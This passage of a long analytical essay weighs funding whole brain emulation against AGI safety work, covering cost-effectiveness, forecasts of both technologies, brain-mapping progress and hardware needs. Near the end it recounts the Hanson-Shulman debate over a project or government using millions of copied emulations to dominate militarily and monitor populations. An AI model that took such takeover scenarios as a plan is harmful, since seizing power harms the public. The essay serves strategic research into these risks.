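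These events probably make some kind of coordinated slowdown more likely than it seemed in April. But helping emulation would take a much stricter moratorium, in which every leading developer, including those in China, stopped for a year or more. By Binder's figures, neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, so a two-week pause would end before the first batch was ready. Slower AI development under closer supervision would not create his scenario either, because AI would still be improving while people built emulations.

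Someone who thinks recent events have doubled the chance of a moratorium, from 10% to 20%, should double Binder's estimate of the return on $100 million, to 0.6 basis points per billion dollars. They may also think AGI safety work has become more valuable, because the same events show that current safeguards can fail.

### Whether the first dollars go further

Binder's figures seem to support a small share for emulation. The first $10 million returns nine times as much per dollar as the next $90 million, so a funder could get half the benefit of a $100 million programme for a tenth of the cost.

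But a donor's first $10 million would add to what other people spend on emulation, which Binder expects to be about $250 million if AGI is five years away. The extra $10 million would be about 4% of the total, so by the method he used for $100 million, it would save about 0.04 months. He instead gives 0.15 months, without explaining why. With 0.04 months, the return would be about 0.4 basis points per billion dollars, only a little higher than for $100 million.

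The larger figure would make sense if a careful donor could find projects about four times as useful as the average. This is possible in a field with so little money, but the case for a small share then depends on which projects the donor chooses. In a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes said that if someone announced plans for emulation research without giving details, he would guess that the work was harmful. He held this view weakly and would want to ask more questions first, as a funder looking for unusually good projects would also have to do.

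The best small project might be to study whether emulation deserves support at all. 80,000 Hours thinks this work may be extremely valuable and knows of nobody doing it full time. Two researchers at $200 an hour could spend three years on it for $2.4 million, with little risk of spillover.

### Work that has to start early

Shulman's concern about lead times also supports a small share for emulation, since money can't always make up for a late start. A law that defines what an emulated person is, and who may copy or delete one, could take decades of debate. Legislators who first considered it after the first successful scan would have to rush.

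Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined when to work on reducing existential risk in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People usually understand a danger better as it gets closer, which favours waiting. But Ord identified kinds of work that are better done early: changing a field's direction before it becomes fixed, building up the people and resources for later work, and starting tasks whose steps must be done in order.

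His reasoning suggests that a funder should be wary of paying for detailed technical work on human emulation today. If AGI will soon do that work better, or show that researchers had been collecting the wrong data, waiting would do little harm. Training a few specialists and starting the legal debate make more sense, because their value depends less on knowing which technology will succeed.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, added an argument about uncertain dates in *Allocating Risk Mitigation across Time* (2015). If a danger arrives early, people will have done less to prepare, so each piece of work will matter more. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of arriving early, when people would have completed 10 units of work, and a 90% chance of arriving late, when they would have completed 100. If the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the work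 already done, a unit done now is worth:

0.10 × (1/10) + 0.90 × (1/100) = 0.010 + 0.009 = 0.019

The early arrival has only a 10% chance but accounts for more than half the value. These numbers are invented, but they show why Cotton-Barratt favoured working early and giving priority to dangers that might come soon. At present this mostly supports work on AGI safety, because AGI could arrive within a few years. Emulation probably won't be possible until after AGI, and much of the preparation for it could be left until then.

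### How much warning each technology would give

In 2010, Shulman suggested that far-sighted donors might do more good on the route with less warning, which at the time seemed to favour work on AGI. Now companies, governments and the public are all watching AI, and its failures make the news. AGI could still arrive faster than society can respond, but few people would say it came without warning.

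Emulation may now come with less warning than AGI. If AGI does most of the research, going from emulating a mouse brain to emulating a human one could take a few months, when it once seemed likely to take decades. Governments would already be struggling with AGI at that point, and almost nobody is preparing for this. A small group could draft rules on consent to scanning, the ownership of copies and the treatment of emulated people, so that they are ready if the technology comes quickly.

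AGI could probably help write those rules as well, but people would still need time to argue about them and decide whether to accept them. The rules would also do little for safety if society had already lost control of AI, which is a further reason to keep this group small.

### The limits of a small field

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so the field could not use a large sum well quickly. At $200 an hour, $10 million would employ five people for five years, $100 million would employ fifty, and $1 billion would employ five hundred, which would more than double the field. Some of the money would go to equipment, but new researchers would still need years of practical training from existing ones. Binder expects even a billion dollars to have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. His assumption that $100 million would save a quarter of a month if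 AGI were three years away is therefore probably too high.

A small field could also lose skills that are hard to replace. If governments halted AI before it reached AGI, experienced emulation researchers would become much more valuable, and nobody could train hundreds of them in a year. Supporting a few laboratories and students would preserve some of this knowledge at a modest cost, although funders would have to consider spillover when choosing laboratories. The argument is weaker if AGI is available during the halt, because it could then replace much of the missing expertise.

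Work on rules and institutions doesn't have to draw on those 500 people, because lawyers, economists and philosophers could do most of it without microscopes or new theories of how synapses change. A funder who wanted to give emulation a small share could start with this work and put everything else into AGI safety. Larger spending on laboratories could wait until a long moratorium looked likely, or until someone had shown in a small animal that experiments on cultured neurons can reveal how its brain learns.

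## Which route could arrive first

Putting nearly all safety effort into AGI makes sense if AGI will arrive before emulation. Binder thinks practically everyone who has compared the dates expects AGI to come first. But forecasts for human emulation have to extrapolate from work on worms and flies, and published AGI forecasts differ by about two decades. The chance that emulation comes first could be around 2% or above a third, depending on which AGI forecast is right.

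### Recording and mapping a brain

Researchers have made more progress mapping the connections between neurons than recording neurons' activity, because they can study the connections in dead tissue for as long as they like.

Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. These recordings last minutes or hours, and most are too slow to catch every electrical spike.

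Researchers can record about a million neurons in a mouse, or roughly 1% of its brain, about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Schons (2026) calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a complete recording would need 14 billion a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. Today's best recordings therefore fall short by a factor of about 700 for mice and 860,000 for people.

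Nobody expects to close the human gap soon, so the plan is to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then infer the behaviour of human neurons from scans. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus have the right kind of data to test it. They recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish as it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. They expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026.

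Brain mapping has become much cheaper. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a wiring diagram of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing errors another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released a tracing tool, PATHFINDER, that cuts this human checking about eightyfold. If it worked that well on a whole mouse brain, the checking would cost $90 million to $260 million. Schons now thinks a first mouse map is possible in about five years. He puts the cost at $100 million in one place and in the low hundreds of millions in another.

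These are still projections. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. A US government programme aims to scan about one thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the largest human sample, which is also about a cubic millimetre.

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. For rodents, checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

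### Worms, flies and mice

Pessimists about whole brain emulation usually cite the roundworm. It has about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it. The best current model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl but can't learn.

Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Some larger animals are easier to record, so failure with the worm doesn't show that recording them is impossible.

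The worm's wiring diagram is also an incomplete guide to how its neurons signal each other. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated individual neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. There is no reason to think larger brains lack this complication.

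Work on flies has received the most publicity. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a paper that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Eon connected the model to a simulated body, but had not released that part of the work.

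*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) explains how little of the 2024 fly model comes from measurement. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total reaches a threshold and then resets. The fly's wiring diagram supplies the connections and the number of synapses in each. Software predicts from the images which chemical each synapse uses. Every model neuron has the same threshold and response speed, because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

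The model still made testable predictions. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The model also predicted which neurons in between would take part. When the researchers activated those neurons in living flies, some of the predictions proved right and others wrong. This is progress in understanding a reflex, but the model leaves out most of what a fly does. Schons notes that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with feeding, and that the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

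*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system by Janelia, Google and partners. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon made demonstrations in which it appeared to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from the fly's senses to its movements. The creator of one said that it had learned a single song in a rhythm game and failed on others, so the virtual fly was hardly using what it saw. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

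Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. It would need a wiring diagram that does not exist yet and, by the lowest credible estimate, is five years away. Eon could simulate 70 million neurons sooner by guessing their connections, but the result would not be an emulation of a mouse brain.

None of these animal models includes the rules for long-term learning. To discover them, researchers would ideally watch the same synapses for days in an intact brain. But the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so each brain can be observed at only one moment. Researchers can follow neurons in a dish for longer, but those neurons receive artificial signals. Binder notes that scientists worked out the classic rules for single types of synapse from roughly a hundred recordings, and that nobody has attempted a full set of rules for even one type of neuron. The human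 brain has perhaps 100 to 1,000 types of neuron. With more money, researchers could buy more microscopes on a fairly predictable schedule, but there is no comparable trend for predicting when they will discover these rules.

### Whether the right details are in the scan

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that copying a brain's wiring would copy its mind. Serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change how neurons respond, and a wiring diagram leaves them out. In the worm *C. elegans*, these chemicals affect every neuron and synapse. A drug can put someone to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without changing any connections.

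Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation must accept either that the mind depends on details smaller than the neuron or that parts of it depend on biological material. In the first case, they would have to scan and simulate far more than they hoped. In the second, no computer could reproduce those parts.

Few researchers now claim that wiring alone is enough, so the first option is less damaging than it sounds. The experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop already expected to need some of the brain's chemistry, and expansion microscopy can label particular proteins. But the date depends heavily on how much chemistry is needed. Schons concedes that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. Binder says current methods can read four to six at a time, and that costs rise in proportion to the number of rounds. At five labels a round, 200 labels would take 40 rounds, and his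 $4 billion scan would cost $160 billion, assuming the tissue survived.

The second option depends on what Mandelbaum calls the biological theory of consciousness. One argument for it comes from experiments in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total. But if the experimenter then points to a row, they can name three or four letters from that row, whichever it is, so they seem to have seen all twelve. Some philosophers infer that we experience more than we can report or reason about, so consciousness must be something other than the availability of information for reporting and reasoning. They suggest that it comes from the brain's particular biology.

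Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled the theory out. If it were true, an emulation might feel nothing. He suspects that wanting something involves feeling, so an emulation without feelings might have no motives and therefore do no work.

This last step is doubtful. If an emulation reproduced the processes that motivate a person to act and enable them to solve problems, it would solve problems too, whether or not it felt anything. The biological theory matters greatly to anyone who hopes to survive as an upload, and to how we should treat emulations, but it gives little reason to change estimates of when a working emulation could exist.

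### Forecasts for emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made the best-known forecast. He assumed that emulation arrives when the last of its three inputs (computing, scanning and neuroscience) is ready:

T = max(T_computer, T_scan, T_neuroscience)

Needing all three to be ready pushes the date back. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by some year, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be one in eight.

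Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. The level of detail varied around a fairly complex model of neurons' electrical activity, and the computing budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion. Serious work on scanning began at a random date within 30 years and took about ten years to succeed, with a standard deviation of ten. He used a standard deviation of 30 years for the neuroscience, which he found hardest to predict. He drew future computing power from curves that were fitted to past progress and eventually levelled off.

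Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. In the other 20% of runs, computers never became good enough, so emulation had arrived by 2064 in about 40% of all runs.

The result depends heavily on the assumed growth in computing power. With older data, the median arrival year was 2059, but 51% of runs never succeeded. When Sandberg assumed that computing power would keep growing exponentially at its long-term rate, the median was 2115. He warned that the inputs were largely his own guesses. A later section covers changes in computing since then.

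The model still helps show how much warning people might get. If computers arrive last, researchers will probably emulate small animals years before they can afford to emulate a person. If neuroscience arrives last, the field could seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, with computers already fast enough to run many copies. Neuroscience came last in 35% of the runs in Sandberg's main set.

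Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) reached a similar view in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, using scenarios instead of a numerical model. They thought the most likely scenario was that emulation would exist by 2063. One of their two main uncertainties was whether anyone would develop the kind of probes that Eth later recommended funding. Nobody has yet done so on the scale they had in mind.

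Schons is more optimistic than Sandberg. He expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years, if someone invests about $100 million. If that works, he suggests about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s.

He describes these dates as optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. By his estimate, mouse emulation could take ten years longer and human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay human emulation until the late 2090s. His budget also assumes that equipment will get cheaper. He calculates that a first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices.

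Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers would combine data from many brains. The safety case requires a copy of a particular person, so the relevant date is later than the one he gives.

### Forecasts for AGI

The fastest forecasts extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures length by how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimates that length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that the length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

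If d is the doubling time in months, the time needed to go from 16 hours to H hours is:

d × log₂(H / 16)

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, models would reach tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours) in spring 2027 and tasks that take a year (about 2,000 hours) in summer 2028. If it doubles every seven months, roughly the rate from 2019 to 2025, the dates would be early 2028 and spring 2030.

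Neither milestone is AGI. A model that succeeds half the time on well-defined software projects might still be unable to run a laboratory or manage a company. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the trend has already passed the range its tests can reliably measure.

In July 2026, the community forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. To count as weakly general, an AI must pass a set of tests that include holding a convincing conversation, doing well in a school mathematics exam and playing an old video game. The general system must also pass harder tests, such as using a robot to assemble a model car from instructions.

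The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The Institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, which has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

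Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the definitions. An AI could be dangerous, or good enough at biology to speed up emulation, long before it surpassed the best lawyers, accountants and novelists. The Institute also found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Both points favour using the earlier AGI dates when comparing AGI with emulation. But benchmarks have often improved faster than AI's usefulness at work, so a date in the 2040s is still possible. Binder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

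### How often emulation would win

A simple model shows how much these dates matter. All of its numbers are invented, though they resemble the forecasts above. Suppose emulation arrives around 2055 and AGI around 2033. Each date follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with a standard deviation of 10 years for emulation and 3 for AGI, and the two are independent. If μ is the average date and σ the standard deviation, with E for emulation and A for AGI, the chance that emulation comes first is:

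P = Φ((μ_A − μ_E) / √(σ_E² + σ_A²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Here the gap is 22 years and the square root is about 10.4, so P = Φ(−2.11), or 1.8%. The table compares this with a later AGI date and shows what happens if someone brings emulation forward by five years.

| | AGI around 2033 (standard deviation 3) | AGI around 2050 (standard deviation 10) |
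|---|---|---|
| Emulation around 2055 | 1.8% | 36% |
| Emulation around 2050 | 5.2% | 50% |
| Gain from five years | 3.4 points | 14 points |

The same scientific achievement changes which technology arrives first four times as often when the two arrival dates are close. The difference is even greater for a small acceleration. The decision model approximates the change in the probability that emulation arrives first as Δp_E ≈ f(0) × Δt, where Δt is the acceleration in years and f(0) is about 0.4 percentage points per year with early AGI and 2.7 with late AGI. The model assumed that a unit of spending would move 0.2 percentage points of probability from de novo AI to emulation. To do that, the unit would have to bring emulation forward by nearly six months with early AGI, but only four weeks with late AGI.

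When emulation is far behind, a larger acceleration also gains more per year. If AGI arrives around 2033, the first year of a five-year acceleration adds about 0.5 percentage points and the fifth adds about 0.9. A small donor's contribution would therefore gain less per year than the average for a large programme, unless others had already closed much of the gap.

Delaying AGI changes the odds as much as speeding up emulation by the same number of years. If a halt moved AGI from 2033 to 2043, emulation would come first 13% of the time. A 20-year halt would raise that to 42%. Someone who wants emulation first and expects AGI soon should therefore consider ways to slow AI before funding microscopes, particularly since slowing AI has no spillover from neuroscience.

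Even 1.8% is probably too high. In the cases behind that figure, human emulation arrives in about 2031 on average. That is hard to believe, because it is within five years and nobody has mapped a mouse brain yet. The normal curve includes such early dates only because it is symmetric, whereas Schons's error bars extend only towards later dates.

### When AI helps to build emulations

The arrival dates of emulation and AGI are linked because better AI also speeds up emulation. Rapid AI progress should bring both technologies earlier than expected, and a stall should delay both.

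If the correlation between the two dates is 0.5, the square root in the formula shrinks to √(σ_E² + σ_A² − σ_E σ_A). Emulation's chance of coming first then falls from 1.8% to 0.7% with AGI around 2033, and from 36% to 31% with AGI around 2050. Emulation is less likely to come first by luck because the breakthroughs that help it tend to help AGI too. Bringing emulation forward by five years raises its chance by 2.1 percentage points instead of 3.4 with early AGI, and by 19 instead of 14 with late AGI.

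Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole emulation process as much as people familiar with recent AI progress might expect. The process involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require handling delicate tissue. The chemistry limits how fast this tissue work can go, and the skills take years to learn. A tenfold improvement in image analysis helps much less once image analysis is no longer the slowest step.

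AGI could speed up the arrival of emulation much more than today's AI tools. If AGI arrived in 2033, Binder's estimate of about a year from AGI to emulation would move emulation from the 2050s to the mid-2030s. His estimates for the individual steps add up to between 7 and 20 months, and he calls six months very optimistic. He also writes that emulation could come several years after AGI but probably not several months after, so a year is near the short end of what he considers plausible.

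The range for the functional model depends mostly on how many batches of neurons researchers have to grow. Two batches would be enough if detailed molecular simulations could replace most of the experiments, with one batch to derive the rules and another to check them. Without the simulations, Binder expects three or four. He estimates that each simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. AI might find much better simulation methods, but it can't make neurons mature much faster.

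The estimate of two to four months for scanning a human brain depends on having tens of thousands of microscopes. Binder calculates that a scan lasting a year would need about 16,000 of a type that does not yet exist at the required resolution. Finishing in three months would take 64,000. The world currently makes a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Binder prices the components at $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, so components for 64,000 would cost $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion, and construction would have to start while researchers were still working on the functional model. With only 16,000 microscopes, the scan would take a year and the total would rise to between 17 and 28 months.

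Building the microscopes early creates another risk, because nobody would know yet which molecules the scan has to record. If the functional model turned out to need three or four rounds of staining instead of one, the scan would take three or four times as long with the same equipment. The scan also destroys the brain, so researchers who later found they had missed an important molecule would need another person's brain.

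Binder's schedule leaves little room for failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a working emulation and each failure adds six months. The expected delay is then 6 × 0.5 / 0.5, or six months. A careful team might also want to test the method on monkeys before scanning a person. In two to four months with an emulated mouse, researchers would learn whether it could run a maze but might not learn how its temperament changed with age.

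The estimate also assumes that AI has removed every obstacle except the physical ones. Binder describes the lag as the time from AGI, but his reasoning refers to superintelligent AI. An AGI only about as good as human scientists would still speed up the work, since there could be many copies of it, but it might take years to find the functional model. If AI then improved slowly, the wait for emulation would be longer, but people would have more time before superintelligence arrived. If AI improved quickly, emulation could follow AGI within a year or two, but only after superintelligence had arrived and helped to build it.

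## What hardware trends change

Sandberg's median date for emulation moved by about fifty years when he changed only his assumption about computers. Computing power also determines whether anyone can run an emulation at all, how many can run at once, and how fast they run. It affects the pace of de novo AI too, because developers train larger models when chips get cheaper. Hardware progress can therefore make emulations more useful while leaving less time before AGI.

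### How much computing an emulation needs

When computers will be powerful enough for whole brain emulation depends on how much of the brain's biology the software has to reproduce. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing power needed at different levels of detail, then extended past price trends to estimate when $1 million would buy it. Their later dates assume that computers improve at the rate ordinary commercial machines had, and their earlier dates assume the faster rate of supercomputers.

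| What the software tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Cautious date | Fast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in a network of simple neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Concentrations of metabolites | 10^25 | 1 million | 2087 | 2044 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 10 million | 2093 | 2048 |
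| Single molecules | 10^43 | 310 trillion | 2201 | 2111 |

Most experts at the 2007 workshop expected the necessary level to lie in the first three rows, which differ by a factor of ten million. A project with $1 billion could reach each level about 19 years sooner on the cautious trend and 11 years sooner on the fast one.

The fast dates look too early even on their own assumptions. They seem to be calculated as if Roadrunner, the leading supercomputer of 2008, cost $1 million, but the Roadmap's appendix puts its price at about $100 million. Correcting this would make the dates about seven years later.

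Actual progress has been closer to the cautious trend. By 2024 the supercomputer El Capitan could do 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million, which gives about 2.9 billion operations a second per dollar. The cautious formula predicts 1.1 billion for 2024, and the fast one predicts 217 billion. The estimate relies on a single machine and a typical price, but the fast formula's prediction is 75 times higher.

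The 2025 report's more detailed case divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets the strength of each synapse vary with its recent use. Running a human brain at normal speed would then take 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, a total Binder takes from the data published with the report. This is about 700 times less than the 2008 figure for electrical activity, mostly because the 2008 model had about 2,000 times as many compartments. On the cautious trend, $1 billion would buy that much processing power in about 2031.

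### From a million chips to twenty thousand

Binder converts this requirement into H100 chips. The H100 is fast at AI because it has special circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but simulating a brain is too irregular to use them. Without them, an H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second. Dividing the requirement by that speed gives 209,000 chips.

Moving data is a bigger problem than arithmetic. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so a simple program would read all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. Binder estimates that this program would need 400,000 to a million chips just to move the data fast enough.

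Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, and between spikes a synapse's state decays along a known curve. A program can therefore skip the synapse until a spike arrives, then calculate all the decay since the last spike in one step. If a neuron fires once a second, this reduces the computation per synapse from 8 × 10,000 = 80,000 operations a second to about 100.

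That is an 800-fold saving, but Binder expects the whole simulation to run only 10 to 50 times faster. For each spike, the chip must access about 2,000 scattered locations in memory. Many spikes must also travel between chips, and the neurons still need updating at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues also note that few simulation programs support this method well, and that the savings shrink in dense networks with many spikes.

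Once the program stops reading idle synapses, memory capacity becomes the limit, because the program must still store them. Binder estimates that the emulation needs 5 petabytes (5,000 terabytes), including the variables involved in long-term learning, which the 2025 case leaves out. Storing some numbers less precisely cuts this to 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 40,000 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each.

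Binder gets down to 20,000 or 10,000 by assuming that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model. Deleting them might be harmless if the emulation only has to be competent, but the safety case rests on copying a particular person, and nobody knows how much of a person's character depends on weak synapses. The figure of 40,000 is safer for that purpose, but it could still be too low, since keeping the learning variables at full precision would raise it to about 56,000.

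Simulating neurons in more detail would change the estimate further. The arithmetic for neurons, at five compartments each, needs only about 2,300 chips, so it hardly affects the total. At 500 compartments each, it would need about 230,000 chips, and skipping idle synapses would not reduce that number.

### What it costs and how fast it runs

At $2 an hour per chip, running one emulation continuously on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips gives $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

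To run an emulation at N times human speed, the chips have to complete a step every 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for everything else. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to finish the neuron updates.

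More chips would help for a while, since each would have fewer neurons to update. But at 1,000 times human speed, each step of the simulation would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. With 2.2 million chips, the arithmetic alone would take that long, leaving no time to communicate. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, less than the length of a large data centre. Signals take milliseconds to cross a real brain, so chips that simulate distant regions might not have to exchange data at every step, but neighbouring chips would still need very fast connections.

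Even five times human speed is optimistic given how existing software performs. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, and the simulation ran about 120 times slower than a brain. Binder's estimate requires software that runs hundreds of times faster on a similar number of chips, with more complex neurons that can also learn.

### How many emulations the world could run

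Binder uses a forecast of the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents.

| End of year | Stock of chips | Emulations using 1% of them | Emulations using all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 9 | 900 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 50 | 5,000 |

These numbers assume 20,000 chips per emulation. They would halve at 40,000 and double at 10,000. The first version of xAI's Colossus, a single large data centre, already had 100,000 H100s, which would be enough for five emulations.

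Growth after 2027 matters more than the current stock of chips, because nobody expects a human emulation before then. If the stock kept doubling every year until 2035, 1% of it could run 12,800 emulations. If it grew by 30% a year, 1% could run about 400. Neither rate is a forecast, but the gap between the results shows how hard it is to predict the size of an early emulated population, even if Binder is right about how many chips each emulation needs.

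### Testing the four-year lead

At five times human speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would give emulations 20 subjective years to work on alignment instead of 4,000. Twenty years is still a long time, but it is only about half a career.

The lead may also be shorter than four years. In a 2008 blog exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Robin Hanson argued that the first project to build a working emulation would probably be no more than about a year ahead. He expected news of its success to attract enormous investment, and he doubted there were many different ways to build an emulation, so rivals could copy the winning approach. Emulations running at five times human speed would have five subjective years during a one-year lead.

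Faster hardware could restore the original argument, but how soon depends on which part of the computer limits emulation speed. Going from five times human speed to 1,000 times requires a 200-fold improvement. Zanichelli and colleagues give growth rates for three kinds of hardware performance, and Sandberg and Bostrom give an older trend for memory latency.

| What limits speed | Past rate of improvement | Time to improve 200-fold |
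|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 times every two years | 10 years |
| Rate of reading memory | 1.6 times every two years | 23 years |
| Rate of moving data between chips | 1.4 times every two years | 31 years |
| Delay in reaching memory | 10 times every 19 years | 43 years |

Emulations depend heavily on the slower trends, so they would speed up less quickly than the headline growth in computing power suggests. It is reasonable to hope for much more than a fivefold speed-up if emulation arrives in the 2050s, but not to count on one if it arrives in the 2030s, soon after AGI.

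A project could run more copies instead of faster ones. Fifty emulations at five times human speed would live through a total of 1,000 subjective years during a four-year lead. This would cost about $70 billion at Binder's prices, enough to hire biological professionals at $200 an hour for 40 times as many hours. The emulations would be worth the extra cost only if the work needed a few minds to think for a long time, or if the project could trust nobody else.

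### Which input arrives last

How fast emulations spread depends partly on whether computers, scanning or the functional model arrives last. If computers come last, somebody will run the first emulation as soon as the hardware is barely good enough. It will perhaps be slow, and too expensive for anyone to run many copies. The number of emulations will then grow as chips improve, which gives governments time to respond.

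If scanning or the functional model comes last, computers will have kept improving while everyone waited. Suppose that a budget could have paid for one emulation L years before the missing piece arrived, and that computing per dollar improves tenfold every D years. When the first emulation becomes possible, the same budget will run this many copies:

copies = 10^(L/D)

| Years of waiting | Cautious trend (D = 6.4) | Fast trend (D = 3.7) |
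|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 22 |
| 10 | 37 | 500 |
| 20 | 1,300 | 250,000 |

After a long wait, society could go from no emulations to thousands as fast as someone could copy the file.

The 2008 exchange shows how different the two worlds could look. Hanson imagined early emulations that cost more than any human worker. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner would use its lead to make emulations cheaper and start selling them when they cost less than workers in some well-paid profession. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. Hanson thought the leader could become immensely rich but would not take over the world.

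Shulman replied that the first project could scan a few experts who shared an ideology, buy much of the world's existing hardware and run copies at high speed. Instead of having to hire from thousands of specialists, it would have millions who began with exactly the same aims. A government that controlled a large share of the world's computers could use such copies to run its military and monitor its population. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideological movements split. He also expected companies to choose people for their earning power rather than their loyalty.

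Their disagreement was mostly about loyalty and secrecy, but Shulman's version also requires a lot of spare hardware. By Binder's central estimate, a million emulations would need 20 billion chips, 200 times the stock forecast for the end of 2027. A project that bought that entire stock could run 5,000 emulations, which could be enough to staff a formidable research programme but not to run a country.

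More efficient software could change that quickly. Hanson expected the first project to find easy efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold gain would cut the requirement to 20 chips per emulation, and the 2027 stock could run five million emulations. If the leader found those gains within its year and kept them secret, Hanson's assumptions would lead to much of Shulman's scenario. Hanson's best reply is that information leaks, and that most gains would come from many small improvements no single group could find alone.

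Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether such savings were possible without much deeper knowledge of the brain. He argued that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also make it smarter. If he was right, the second transition could begin almost as soon as emulations became cheap. Binder allows that large savings may be possible, because one estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is about 1,000 times lower than what his emulation requires. But he doubts that a compressed copy would develop over the years as the original person would.

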